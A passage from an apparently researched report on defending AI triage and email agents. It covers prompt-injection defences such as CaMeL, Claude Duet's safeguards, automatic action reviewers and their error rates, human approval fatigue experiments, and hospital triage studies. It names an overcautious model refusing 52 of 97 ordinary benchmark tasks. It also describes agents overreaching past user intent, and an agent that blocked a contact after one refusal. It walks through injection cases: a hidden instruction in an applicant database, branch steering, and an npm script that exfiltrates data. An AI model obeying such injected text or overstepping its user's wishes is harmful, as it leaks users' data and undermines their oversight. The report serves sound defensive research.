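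Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others, such as email and calendar agents. They found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent on Slack, and the applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately.

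Two other papers measured the drawbacks of strict security on AgentDojo. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans before it reads untrusted data, with and without rules on where that data may go. *The Same Zero* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | None | 36.1% | 78.4% |
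| | CaMeL in each agent | 0.5% | 38.1% |
| | Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.7% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | None | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| | CaMeL in each agent | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| | Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| *SPA* | Plan first | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| | Plan first, with data rules | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| *The Same Zero*, banking | None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| | Offering only selected tools | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| | The paper's own defence | 0.5% | 79.7% |

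The strictest defences stopped every attack but also blocked much of the agents' work. In *SPA*, the data rules stopped the four attacks out of 949 that still succeeded without them, but cut the share of completed tasks by almost half. The defence proposed in *The Same Zero* seems to balance security and completed work better, but all three attacks that got past it changed a password, which could be worse than many smaller failures.

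Better models lose fewer completed tasks when CaMeL is added. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the 45 it accepted, it completed 41 without CaMeL and 38 with either version of CaMeL. That loss is small, but 45 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence that CaMeL makes a good model less useful for no benefit, because AgentDojo's attacks are old and don't adapt to the model. GPT-5.5 was far from immune in *BrowseSafe++*, where attackers could revise their wording. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its evaluation partly because leading models already resist its attacks. A design like CaMeL is valuable mainly because it can protect against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and a fixed benchmark can't measure that protection.

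### Why triage is hard to plan in advance

Most task failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before the data is read, and the data sometimes shows that another step is necessary. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

Triage often involves such cases, because the agent has to deal with whatever arrives. A program could have the quarantined model rate each message and alert Petrie when a rating exceeds a threshold, but it could hardly include instructions for a cancelled flight that makes a train the better choice. A designer could end the program at the alert and treat Petrie's reply as a new request with a new program, but Petrie would then have to start every job herself.

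CaMeL would have protected Petrie's contract, since no email could have added a step that forwarded it. It wouldn't reliably protect her from a forced miss, because untrusted text can still influence which of the program's existing paths the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. If the program files routine messages and raises urgent ones, a sender who gets the quarantined model to rate a price increase as routine hides it from her without breaking any rule.

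Attackers can also supply false facts instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this against CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with the two models separated, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies and never with its strict ones. The strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as when a program marks a message "urgent" only if the text mentions a deadline. The program supplies the word "urgent", but the sender influences whether it appears.

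This tracking is hard to get right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports cases in which untrusted data causes the program to skip a step and CaMeL still labels the result as trusted. The paper also notes that CaMeL has no formal proof of soundness, although guarantees are its strongest selling point.

Tracking every influence causes the opposite problem, called label creep. Almost everything a triage agent handles comes from somebody's email, so the untrusted label spreads to nearly all its work, and a strict policy would make the agent ask Petrie about most of it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs really affected each action. On one small model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes.

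It also helps to tell a blocked agent what it can do next. *APPA* gives the agent a plan for continuing safely. Without these plans, the agent still resisted every attack but completed only 35.0% of one benchmark's office tasks. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its data-flow rules raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% and cut successful attacks by 23.7%, so security doesn't always make an agent less useful. For one model that was already nearly perfect, though, the rules blocked some safe actions.

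Few people can use these designs yet. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL.

### Claude Duet's safeguards

Commercial products combine simpler protections. Anthropic described Duet's in October 2026, and Help Net Security reported the details.

Before Duet sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information, it shows the user an approval card with the proposed action, its content, its destination and any recipients. The card is outside the model, so a hidden instruction can't be used to approve the action, though it could still affect what the agent proposes.

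A separate automatic check, also outside the model, tests whether each action matches what the user wanted. It could catch an action that Petrie would have approved without looking.

Another model, a classifier, checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive data. Anthropic instructs Duet never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government ID numbers, even if the user asks. Duet needs explicit consent to share health or financial details, and an instruction to send them can count as consent. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit the new version for approval. Like the agents in *AgentCIScope*, the classifier probably protects card numbers better than it protects remarks about a client's divorce.

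Duet also keeps credentials away from the model. The user types a password into a form that encrypts it and sends it straight to Duet's cloud browser, and a separate service adds the sign-in tokens for connected apps. A hijacked model therefore can't reveal Petrie's password, although it could still misuse an account she has signed in to. Anthropic warns that attackers may imitate the password form. The user approves each purchase, and Duet pays with a virtual card, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*.

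Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even with the user's approval. Unlike the approval card, this ban protects Petrie even when she approves everything.

Anthropic acknowledges that its checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages during the research preview. Disconnecting an app stops new access, but what Duet has already stored stays in its memory until the user resets it. If Petrie's Tuesday permission worked this way, the agent would lose access to her mailbox at midnight but still remember the client's divorce on Wednesday.

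Other companies have made less detailed or less convincing promises. Google published what it calls an "aspirational framework" for secure agents (Willison, 2025, *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*). Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet* casts doubt on Anthropic's assurances, saying that Meta broke a similar promise about Muse.

### How an automatic reviewer works

Duet's intent check is an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks another agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained in detail how they built their own reviewers for coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers.

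Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of checks. One scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack it. The other reviews what the agent is about to do. Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, without review. It also allows edits within the current project, because programmers can inspect and undo them. For all other actions, the second layer runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reasons through anything the first flagged.

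The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic hides what the agent has read so that injected text can't reach the reviewer. It also hides what the agent says about its actions so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. If Petrie's agent had had such a reviewer when the stranger's email arrived, the reviewer wouldn't have seen the email, but it would have seen that the agent was about to send a contract to an unknown address and that Petrie had never asked for this.

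If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the user.

OpenAI's Auto-review lets an agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and uses an automatic reviewer to decide whether the agent may act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use within OpenAI with 10,000 actions. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked to take the other 720 outside it. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, the user would have received all 720 requests.

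### Published error rates

The companies measured these rates themselves, on coding work.

| Reviewer | Test actions | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 by Anthropic employees' agents | 0.4% | |
| Auto mode | 52 real ones that exceeded the user's wishes | | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented data leaks | | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Real ones that users had approved | 0.9% | |
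| Auto-review | Invented ones that exceeded the user's wishes | | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Invented prompt injections | | 0.7% |

These figures don't show which reviewer is better, because the companies tested them on different actions. OpenAI's 0.9% covers only actions outside the sandbox and assumes that users were right to approve them, though some surely approved without reading. The 0.7% rises to 9.8% if the test includes deletions and data tampering, but Trębacz and colleagues say most of those misses weren't serious.

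The 17% is the most informative figure for Petrie because it comes from real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help. It is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. If Petrie wrote "sort out the contract today", a reviewer might treat this as permission to accept the lawyer's changes.

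The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped, and it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Most blocks could still be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the two checks together would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. This is tolerable because the agent usually just tries again after a mistaken block, without interrupting anyone.

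Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Auto mode now also blocks sending code or secrets to outsiders even if the user asks for it, so errors in judging whether the user agreed should matter less. Anthropic also reports that auto mode did better than human reviewers in a controlled study. In an independent test in April with deliberately ambiguous instructions, auto mode failed to block 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

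Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review is no guarantee of security and say that testers misled it into approving some commands.

### From code to email

Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, so automatic review is no longer only for programmers. There is some evidence that it works outside coding. According to The Decoder, no attacks succeeded in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 when auto mode was on, and the success rate without it was 3.7%. But that test covered only attacks, and the error rates for cases where an agent oversteps on its own still come from coding.

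Those rates could be worse for triage. A programmer usually gives a coding agent a specific task, and the reviewer can compare each action with it. Petrie may have written her triage agent's instructions weeks ago, before the lawyer or the contract was involved. A strict reviewer would block much of the agent's useful work, and a lenient one would have to guess what she wanted.

Mistakes in email are also harder to undo. Auto mode can leave many file edits unreviewed because programmers keep earlier versions, but Petrie can't recall an acceptance once the lawyer has read it. Her reviewer would have to examine nearly every outgoing message, and a short delay before sending would give her a chance to stop any mistakes the reviewer missed.

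A reviewer that can't see incoming mail also can't check the facts behind a reply. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in coding, where the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. In Petrie's case, the reviewer couldn't check whether an address came from the lawyer's letterhead or a stranger's email. A fixed list of recipients would help because it blocks any address not on the list, wherever the agent found it. Claude Code already allows fixed rules to be combined with an automatic reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's rules forbidding particular tools apply in every mode, including the one that skips the automatic reviewer.

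## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Fixed rules and automatic reviewers settle some of an agent's actions without the user, and most products ask the user about at least some of the rest. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in April and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works. They argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what the user wants. Joan Petrie knows better than any model whether she would accept a lawyer's changes, but she uses that knowledge in answering an approval request only if she reads it closely enough to notice a problem. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often people notice.

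### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August, when it announced that auto mode, its automatic reviewer, would become the default in Claude Code. An outside company gave 1,053 paid software testers tasks to complete with the coding agent in isolated test environments. The testers approved or refused the commands the agent proposed. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that the experimenters were measuring their response to it.

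Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode would have blocked it in 937 of the sessions, or 89%.

If people and auto mode made their errors independently, about 9.5% of the dangerous commands would get past both. In Anthropic's breakdown, auto mode alone blocked 800 commands, the testers alone blocked six, both blocked 137, and the remaining 110, or 10.4%, would have got past both. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Commands that got past auto mode apparently tended to get past people too, so a person adds less protection behind an automatic reviewer than you would expect from their separate rates. In practice that person would see far fewer requests and might look harder at each one, but this experiment did not test that.

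Anthropic wanted to show that auto mode was safe enough to be the default, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. But a slight bias in the choice of commands could not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Willison, who is usually suspicious of such claims, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

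With 1,053 testers, the true refusal rate for such testers is probably between 12% and 16%. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether a few careful people would refuse nearly all such commands or everybody would refuse one occasionally. That difference matters to a company deciding who should approve its agents' actions. The setting may also have made people less careful. A tester who would never let an agent wipe her own laptop may not worry about a test machine, whereas Petrie approves messages to her own clients. On the other hand, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than an email in which only the address is wrong.

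### Approval in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests in their ordinary work, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions*. This high rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, someone who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9% of them.

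How people avoid approval requests is better evidence of fatigue. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or ticked "Do not ask again". A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests already switched off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't intended occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This only weakly supports the experiment's findings, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

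### How attention falls with repetition

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far. However, each tester saw at most one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more requests, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

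Two papers followed the same people for longer, using records of programmers reviewing code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' submissions didn't get smaller, so looser standards overall or easier submissions wouldn't explain the change.

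The reviewers may have had good reasons to approve more. They could have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those. The paper treats more approvals and fewer comments as a sign of habituation, but reviewers who correctly trusted the code would also comment less. To distinguish habituation from justified trust, researchers would have to check whether the later approvals let through more faults.

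*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reanalysed the data and found a smaller rise, of 6.1 points, between early and late reviews. It also describes a classifier that looks for habituation in how a reviewer's comments change, with an F1 score of 0.74. A similar classifier could warn a company that an employee had stopped reading. Petrie taps yes or no without writing comments, so software would have to rely on weaker signs, such as how long she takes.

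### A game in which people expected threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player approved a third of the dangerous commands, whereas 86% of Anthropic's testers approved theirs.

The players probably did better because they knew they were looking for threats, and because threats made up about 34% of the commands. Time pressure can't explain it, since it should have made them miss more. Suppose some odd detail, such as an unfamiliar address, is five times as common in dangerous requests as in harmless ones. In the game, a request with that detail would have about a 72% chance of being dangerous. If only one in 500 of Petrie's requests were dangerous, the chance would be about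 1%. She should still check, but about 99 of every 100 checks would find nothing, and most people would eventually stop making them.

The players had also chosen to play, and they judged different commands than Anthropic's testers did, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of expecting threats. Suspicion led players to block safe commands as well. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked one harmless change to a software setting 59% of the time.

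The game is more useful for comparing threats. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the machine, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's job, such as opening a file of stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has saved under that name. 65% of players approved it even though a log just above the request showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

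Players missed three such commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Willison describes a similar attack in which a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch files with a tool that also steals data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop it. In both cases the command looks ordinary because the harm is in the program it starts. Petrie would face the same difficulty if her agent asked to send "survey-notes.pdf" to her accountant and the file included a client's remarks about his divorce.

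### Approval screens that show consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent later asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the person approving the request has no reason to object.

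The researchers split 80 unpaid volunteers evenly among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, in email and calendar, document, and purchasing tasks. The simplest screen described the action briefly. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third, the log screen, also showed the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the consequence screen, contained the same facts but put a summary above the buttons. In the invoice example, the summary showed that the attachment contained material from the raw rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's restriction.

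| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen did 7.9 points better than the log screen, but the uncertainty ranges from about 20 points better to about 4 points worse. Its only benefit over the log might be that people decided about five seconds faster. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 with either screen.

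Hossain and colleagues also found that volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests with the consequence screen and 8% with the short description. Suppose Petrie behaved like these volunteers and only one request in 100 were unsafe. Over 1,000 requests, she would stop about three more unsafe actions with the consequence screen than with the short description, but she would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours deciding. The extra caution could be worthwhile for contracts and payments but not for moving a newsletter.

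Her behaviour would probably change if unsafe requests were that rare. Half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, which would keep anyone alert. They also knew the accounts weren't theirs.

The summary has to come from software that tracks where each file's contents came from, because a deceived agent can't be trusted to describe its own actions. When the researchers tested their software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations. They designed the volunteers' screens on the assumption that the summaries were correct, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do when one was wrong. Someone who has learned to rely on the summary might read the rest of the screen less carefully than someone who never had one.

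### Rules that people write in advance

A user could avoid some approval requests by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and payments. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

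In one group, people approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
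|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model filters requests | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the filtering model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. After the random assignment, Yan recruited some people only for the rules group, which could have made the groups less comparable. Among the 94 participants recruited before this, the gap between the rules and asking every time was larger, at 25 points.

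Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. Every attempt to read private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate attempt, but only ten of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known in advance that every attempt would be overreach, and a person who expects to need an exception has good reason to choose "ask".

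This explains why the rules blocked so little by themselves, but not why people approved more overreach when asked. One possible reason is that the most cautious people had already chosen "never" and so didn't see the requests, but that can explain only part of the difference. In the rules group, 19 of the 31 people who were asked approved the lounge pass. Even if the four who weren't asked are counted as refusing, the approval rate is 54%, compared with 32% among people who decided on every action. Writing the rules may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, although people in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

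The word "overreach" also makes some approvals sound worse than they were, because Yan applied it to any action the task hadn't called for, whether or not the participant wanted it. Nearly everyone agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and a traveller might well want that call. When Yan compared outcomes with preferences that participants had stated beforehand, the rules group did about as well as the filter group. But participants in the rules group still approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

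### How people explain their approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners why they approve agents' actions. They interviewed 18 people, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers suggest that careful reading is rarer.

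Interviewees found the approval requests tiring. One called reading them "exhausting", and another thought they defeated the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About a third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees also relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, which is sensible if the sandbox contains the damage.

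More than three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% look more closely at anything unexpected. Two thirds are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works badly against an attack designed to look like part of the task. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

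Fifty-nine percent of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. This suggests that programmers start with more caution about private data than Yan's participants showed, since only ten of those 35 ruled out access to it. The finding doesn't predict whether people will refuse to use triage agents, because the respondents were thinking of agents that help with programming, which seldom need someone's email, whereas a triage agent is useless without it.

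Salerno and colleagues conclude that an agent shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired. If Petrie approves ten replies without reading them, her agent shouldn't assume it can send the eleventh without asking. They also point out that a refusal is ambiguous. The user may object to one action or to the whole approach, and the agent needs to know which. In KnowU-Bench, the simulated user refused an offer to deal with a text from "Bob", and the agent then blocked Bob's number. A button for "not this, and nothing like it" might have prevented that, if software outside the agent enforced it.

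### Automation complacency

Psychologists studied this behaviour in pilots and other operators long before language models. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it usually works, and automation bias is following its advice even when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both as a result of how people divide their attention between tasks, giving less to whatever seems least likely to need it.

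On this account, Petrie approves requests without reading them because her experience is that the agent is nearly always right, not simply because she is lazy. More warnings to pay attention won't change that experience. The account also implies that people become worse supervisors as agents improve. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 50 requests and Petrie catches half of them, so that one request in 100 does harm. If a better model proposes harmful actions only once in 500 requests but she now catches a tenth of them, about one request in 556 does harm. She is much safer overall, but nearly all of her safety now comes from the model, and she would be poorly protected if an attacker found a way to deceive it.

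Complacency also makes misses harder to catch. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people without an aid missed only 3%. Both groups had the instruments in front of them, but those with the aid had come to rely on its warnings. Of these experiments, this one is closest to what happens when a triage agent fails to alert someone. An approval request at least shows Petrie the action, but if the agent doesn't mention the school bulletin, she has to think of looking for it herself.

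### Fewer requests

Most of the evidence on how to design approval requests comes from people judging code. Only the 193 participants in Yan's and Hossain's experiments judged emails, files and purchases, and none of these were the participants' own.

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask people less often, which an automatic reviewer makes possible. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

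Yan's experiment was a small test of this. People whose model filtered the requests saw ten instead of 18, but they approved slightly more overreach. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The sessions were also too short to cause much fatigue, since the sharpest decline Anthropic found came after 50 requests. The filter may also have led people to think that someone had already checked the requests they saw. A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive either five or 50 requests a day for several weeks, and include the same unsafe request in both groups.

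If the model wrongly allows an action, the user never gets a chance to refuse it. As with alerts, a designer has to compare the harm from those errors with the harm from inattentive approvals. Anthropic's experiment favours the model by a wide margin for judging clearly dangerous commands, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a model should decide which of Petrie's clients may know that she is in hospital.

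### Whole plans and visible effects

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly pay more attention to plans, but they may reject one because they prefer a different method, not because they have found a danger. Nobody planted a dangerous step in a plan to test whether users would notice it, so these figures don't establish that people should approve plans instead of steps.

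Approving a plan once also leaves the user with no say over what happens later. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress at points during a task instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show which arrangement catches more errors. For triage, a sensible compromise would be for the user to approve a plan for each matter. When her flight is cancelled, Petrie could approve a plan to book a train, tell the client and cancel the hotel. The agent would have to ask again before doing anything else, and software outside the agent would have to enforce that limit.

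The evidence is better for showing people the effect of an action instead of the command. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the consequence screen as with the short description, although most of the reduction came from the facts the screen added. Plain language alone isn't enough. Yan described every action in ordinary words, with the amount or recipient, and people who had to decide on every one still approved 40% of those that overreached.

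For Petrie's contract, an approval request that offered to "send reply to lawyer" would be nearly useless. It would be better for the agent to tell her that the reply accepts all the lawyer's changes, goes to an address she has used before, and can't be withdrawn after sending. The agent should also show her the changes, so she could check its summary if something looked odd.

### Extra friction for irreversible actions

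Designers could also make irreversible actions harder to approve. Petrie might have to type the client's name before accepting a contract, or wait ten minutes before the agent deleted anything permanently. None of these experiments compared such measures with an ordinary approval button, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than on their results.

People may not take more care over irreversible actions without help. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check deletions more carefully. But among Yan's participants who decided on every action, 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number let it add $12 of travel insurance. Participants may have thought the timesheet didn't matter, so this doesn't prove they were careless, but the word "permanently" doesn't seem to have made them noticeably more cautious.

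Yan suggests the opposite for actions that people can reverse. The agent could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels, or act at once and offer an undo button. This would save attention for decisions that need it, though Yan didn't test it either. It suits labelling or archiving a message better than sending one, but even archiving could cause a miss if Petrie didn't notice the countdown.

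The friction would have to stay rare. Typing a client's name twice a month might make Petrie stop and read the contract, but if she had to do it for every reply, she would soon type the name as automatically as she now taps yes.

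## Field studies in hospitals, security teams and offices

Experimenters who plant a dangerous request know who failed to notice it, but in real use somebody has to find the misses afterwards. Hospitals are a good place to look, because a patient whom the software overlooked often appears later in the hospital's records. Most hospital software is simpler than a triage agent, since it scores a message or a patient and leaves the rest to staff, but it also has to identify what deserves someone's attention.

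### Sorting patients' messages by urgency

American patients sent their doctors an average of 2.5 messages each through online portals in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. A clinic's inbox is much like Joan Petrie's, except that a patient could die if the clinic misses a message.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested whether software could tell which of 2,000 text messages from patients to a care network in three states pointed to a hazard. The patients were on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each one without seeing the software's answers and found a hazard, such as signs of a heart problem or an overdose, in 165 messages.

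| Method | Messages flagged | Hazards caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 29.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 1.8% | 23.1% |
| A screen set for high recall | 72.9% | 85.5% | 9.7% |
| Flag if two or more of 13 tools do | 87.8% | 93.9% | 8.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude missed more than two thirds of the hazards and Gemini missed nearly all, although the researchers had told all three to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. When the researchers also showed the models eight similar messages that physicians had labelled, GPT-5.5 and Claude missed even more.

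The methods with high recall got it mainly by flagging most of the messages. Flagging 73% of messages at random would have caught about 73% of the hazards, so the screen's 85.5% is only a modest improvement. About one in 24 of the messages flagged by at most one of the 13 tools still contained a hazard.

Changing the alert threshold wouldn't have solved this. The study included two versions of a tool the network already used. One caught 154 of the 165 hazards but flagged 91% of all messages. The researchers had tuned the other version's threshold for high recall on separate messages, but it caught only four hazards. The scores behind both versions ranked a hazard above a harmless message only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

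A triage agent might do better, because each tool in this study saw only one message, without the patient's records or earlier messages. The researchers also removed messages that were only about appointments, bills or refills, which would have been easy to clear. But they found no method accurate enough to work without a physician, even though the language models were only months old when tested.

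### A live system for mental health crises

Software has done much better at a narrower task. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Cerebral, an American online mental health company, used to find messages from patients in crisis, including those considering suicide. The software first discards messages that contain no terms from a long list of crisis terms. A simple statistical model then estimates the probability that each remaining message indicates a crisis, and the software posts those at 1% or higher to a Slack channel for crisis specialists. A threshold that low makes sense if missing a crisis is about a hundred times as harmful as sending a needless alert.

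In October 2022 the system handled 102,471 messages, of which about one in 190 came from a patient in crisis. Its recall was 97.5% and its precision was 66%, so specialists would have received roughly 25 alerts a day from more than 3,000 messages. The recall figure may be too high, because the paper gives two different counts, 4 and 28, for the crisis messages that the word filter discarded. If 28 is correct, recall was still good, at about 93%.

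The specialists typically assessed a flagged message 8 to 13 minutes after the patient sent it. Before the system, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response to a chat message. Swaminathan and colleagues call this a reduction of nearly two orders of magnitude, but they compare an average for all messages with a median for flagged ones, and a few very long waits can raise an average a lot. The improvement is surely real, but smaller than the figures suggest. Specialists usually responded within a minute of the software posting an alert, so almost all of the remaining delay came before the alert.

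The software's task was easier than that of the tools in Basu and colleagues' study, because people in crisis often use recognisable words and the developers had trained the software on messages from the same service. A triage agent could probably recognise a few well-defined kinds of urgent message more reliably than it could recognise "anything important".

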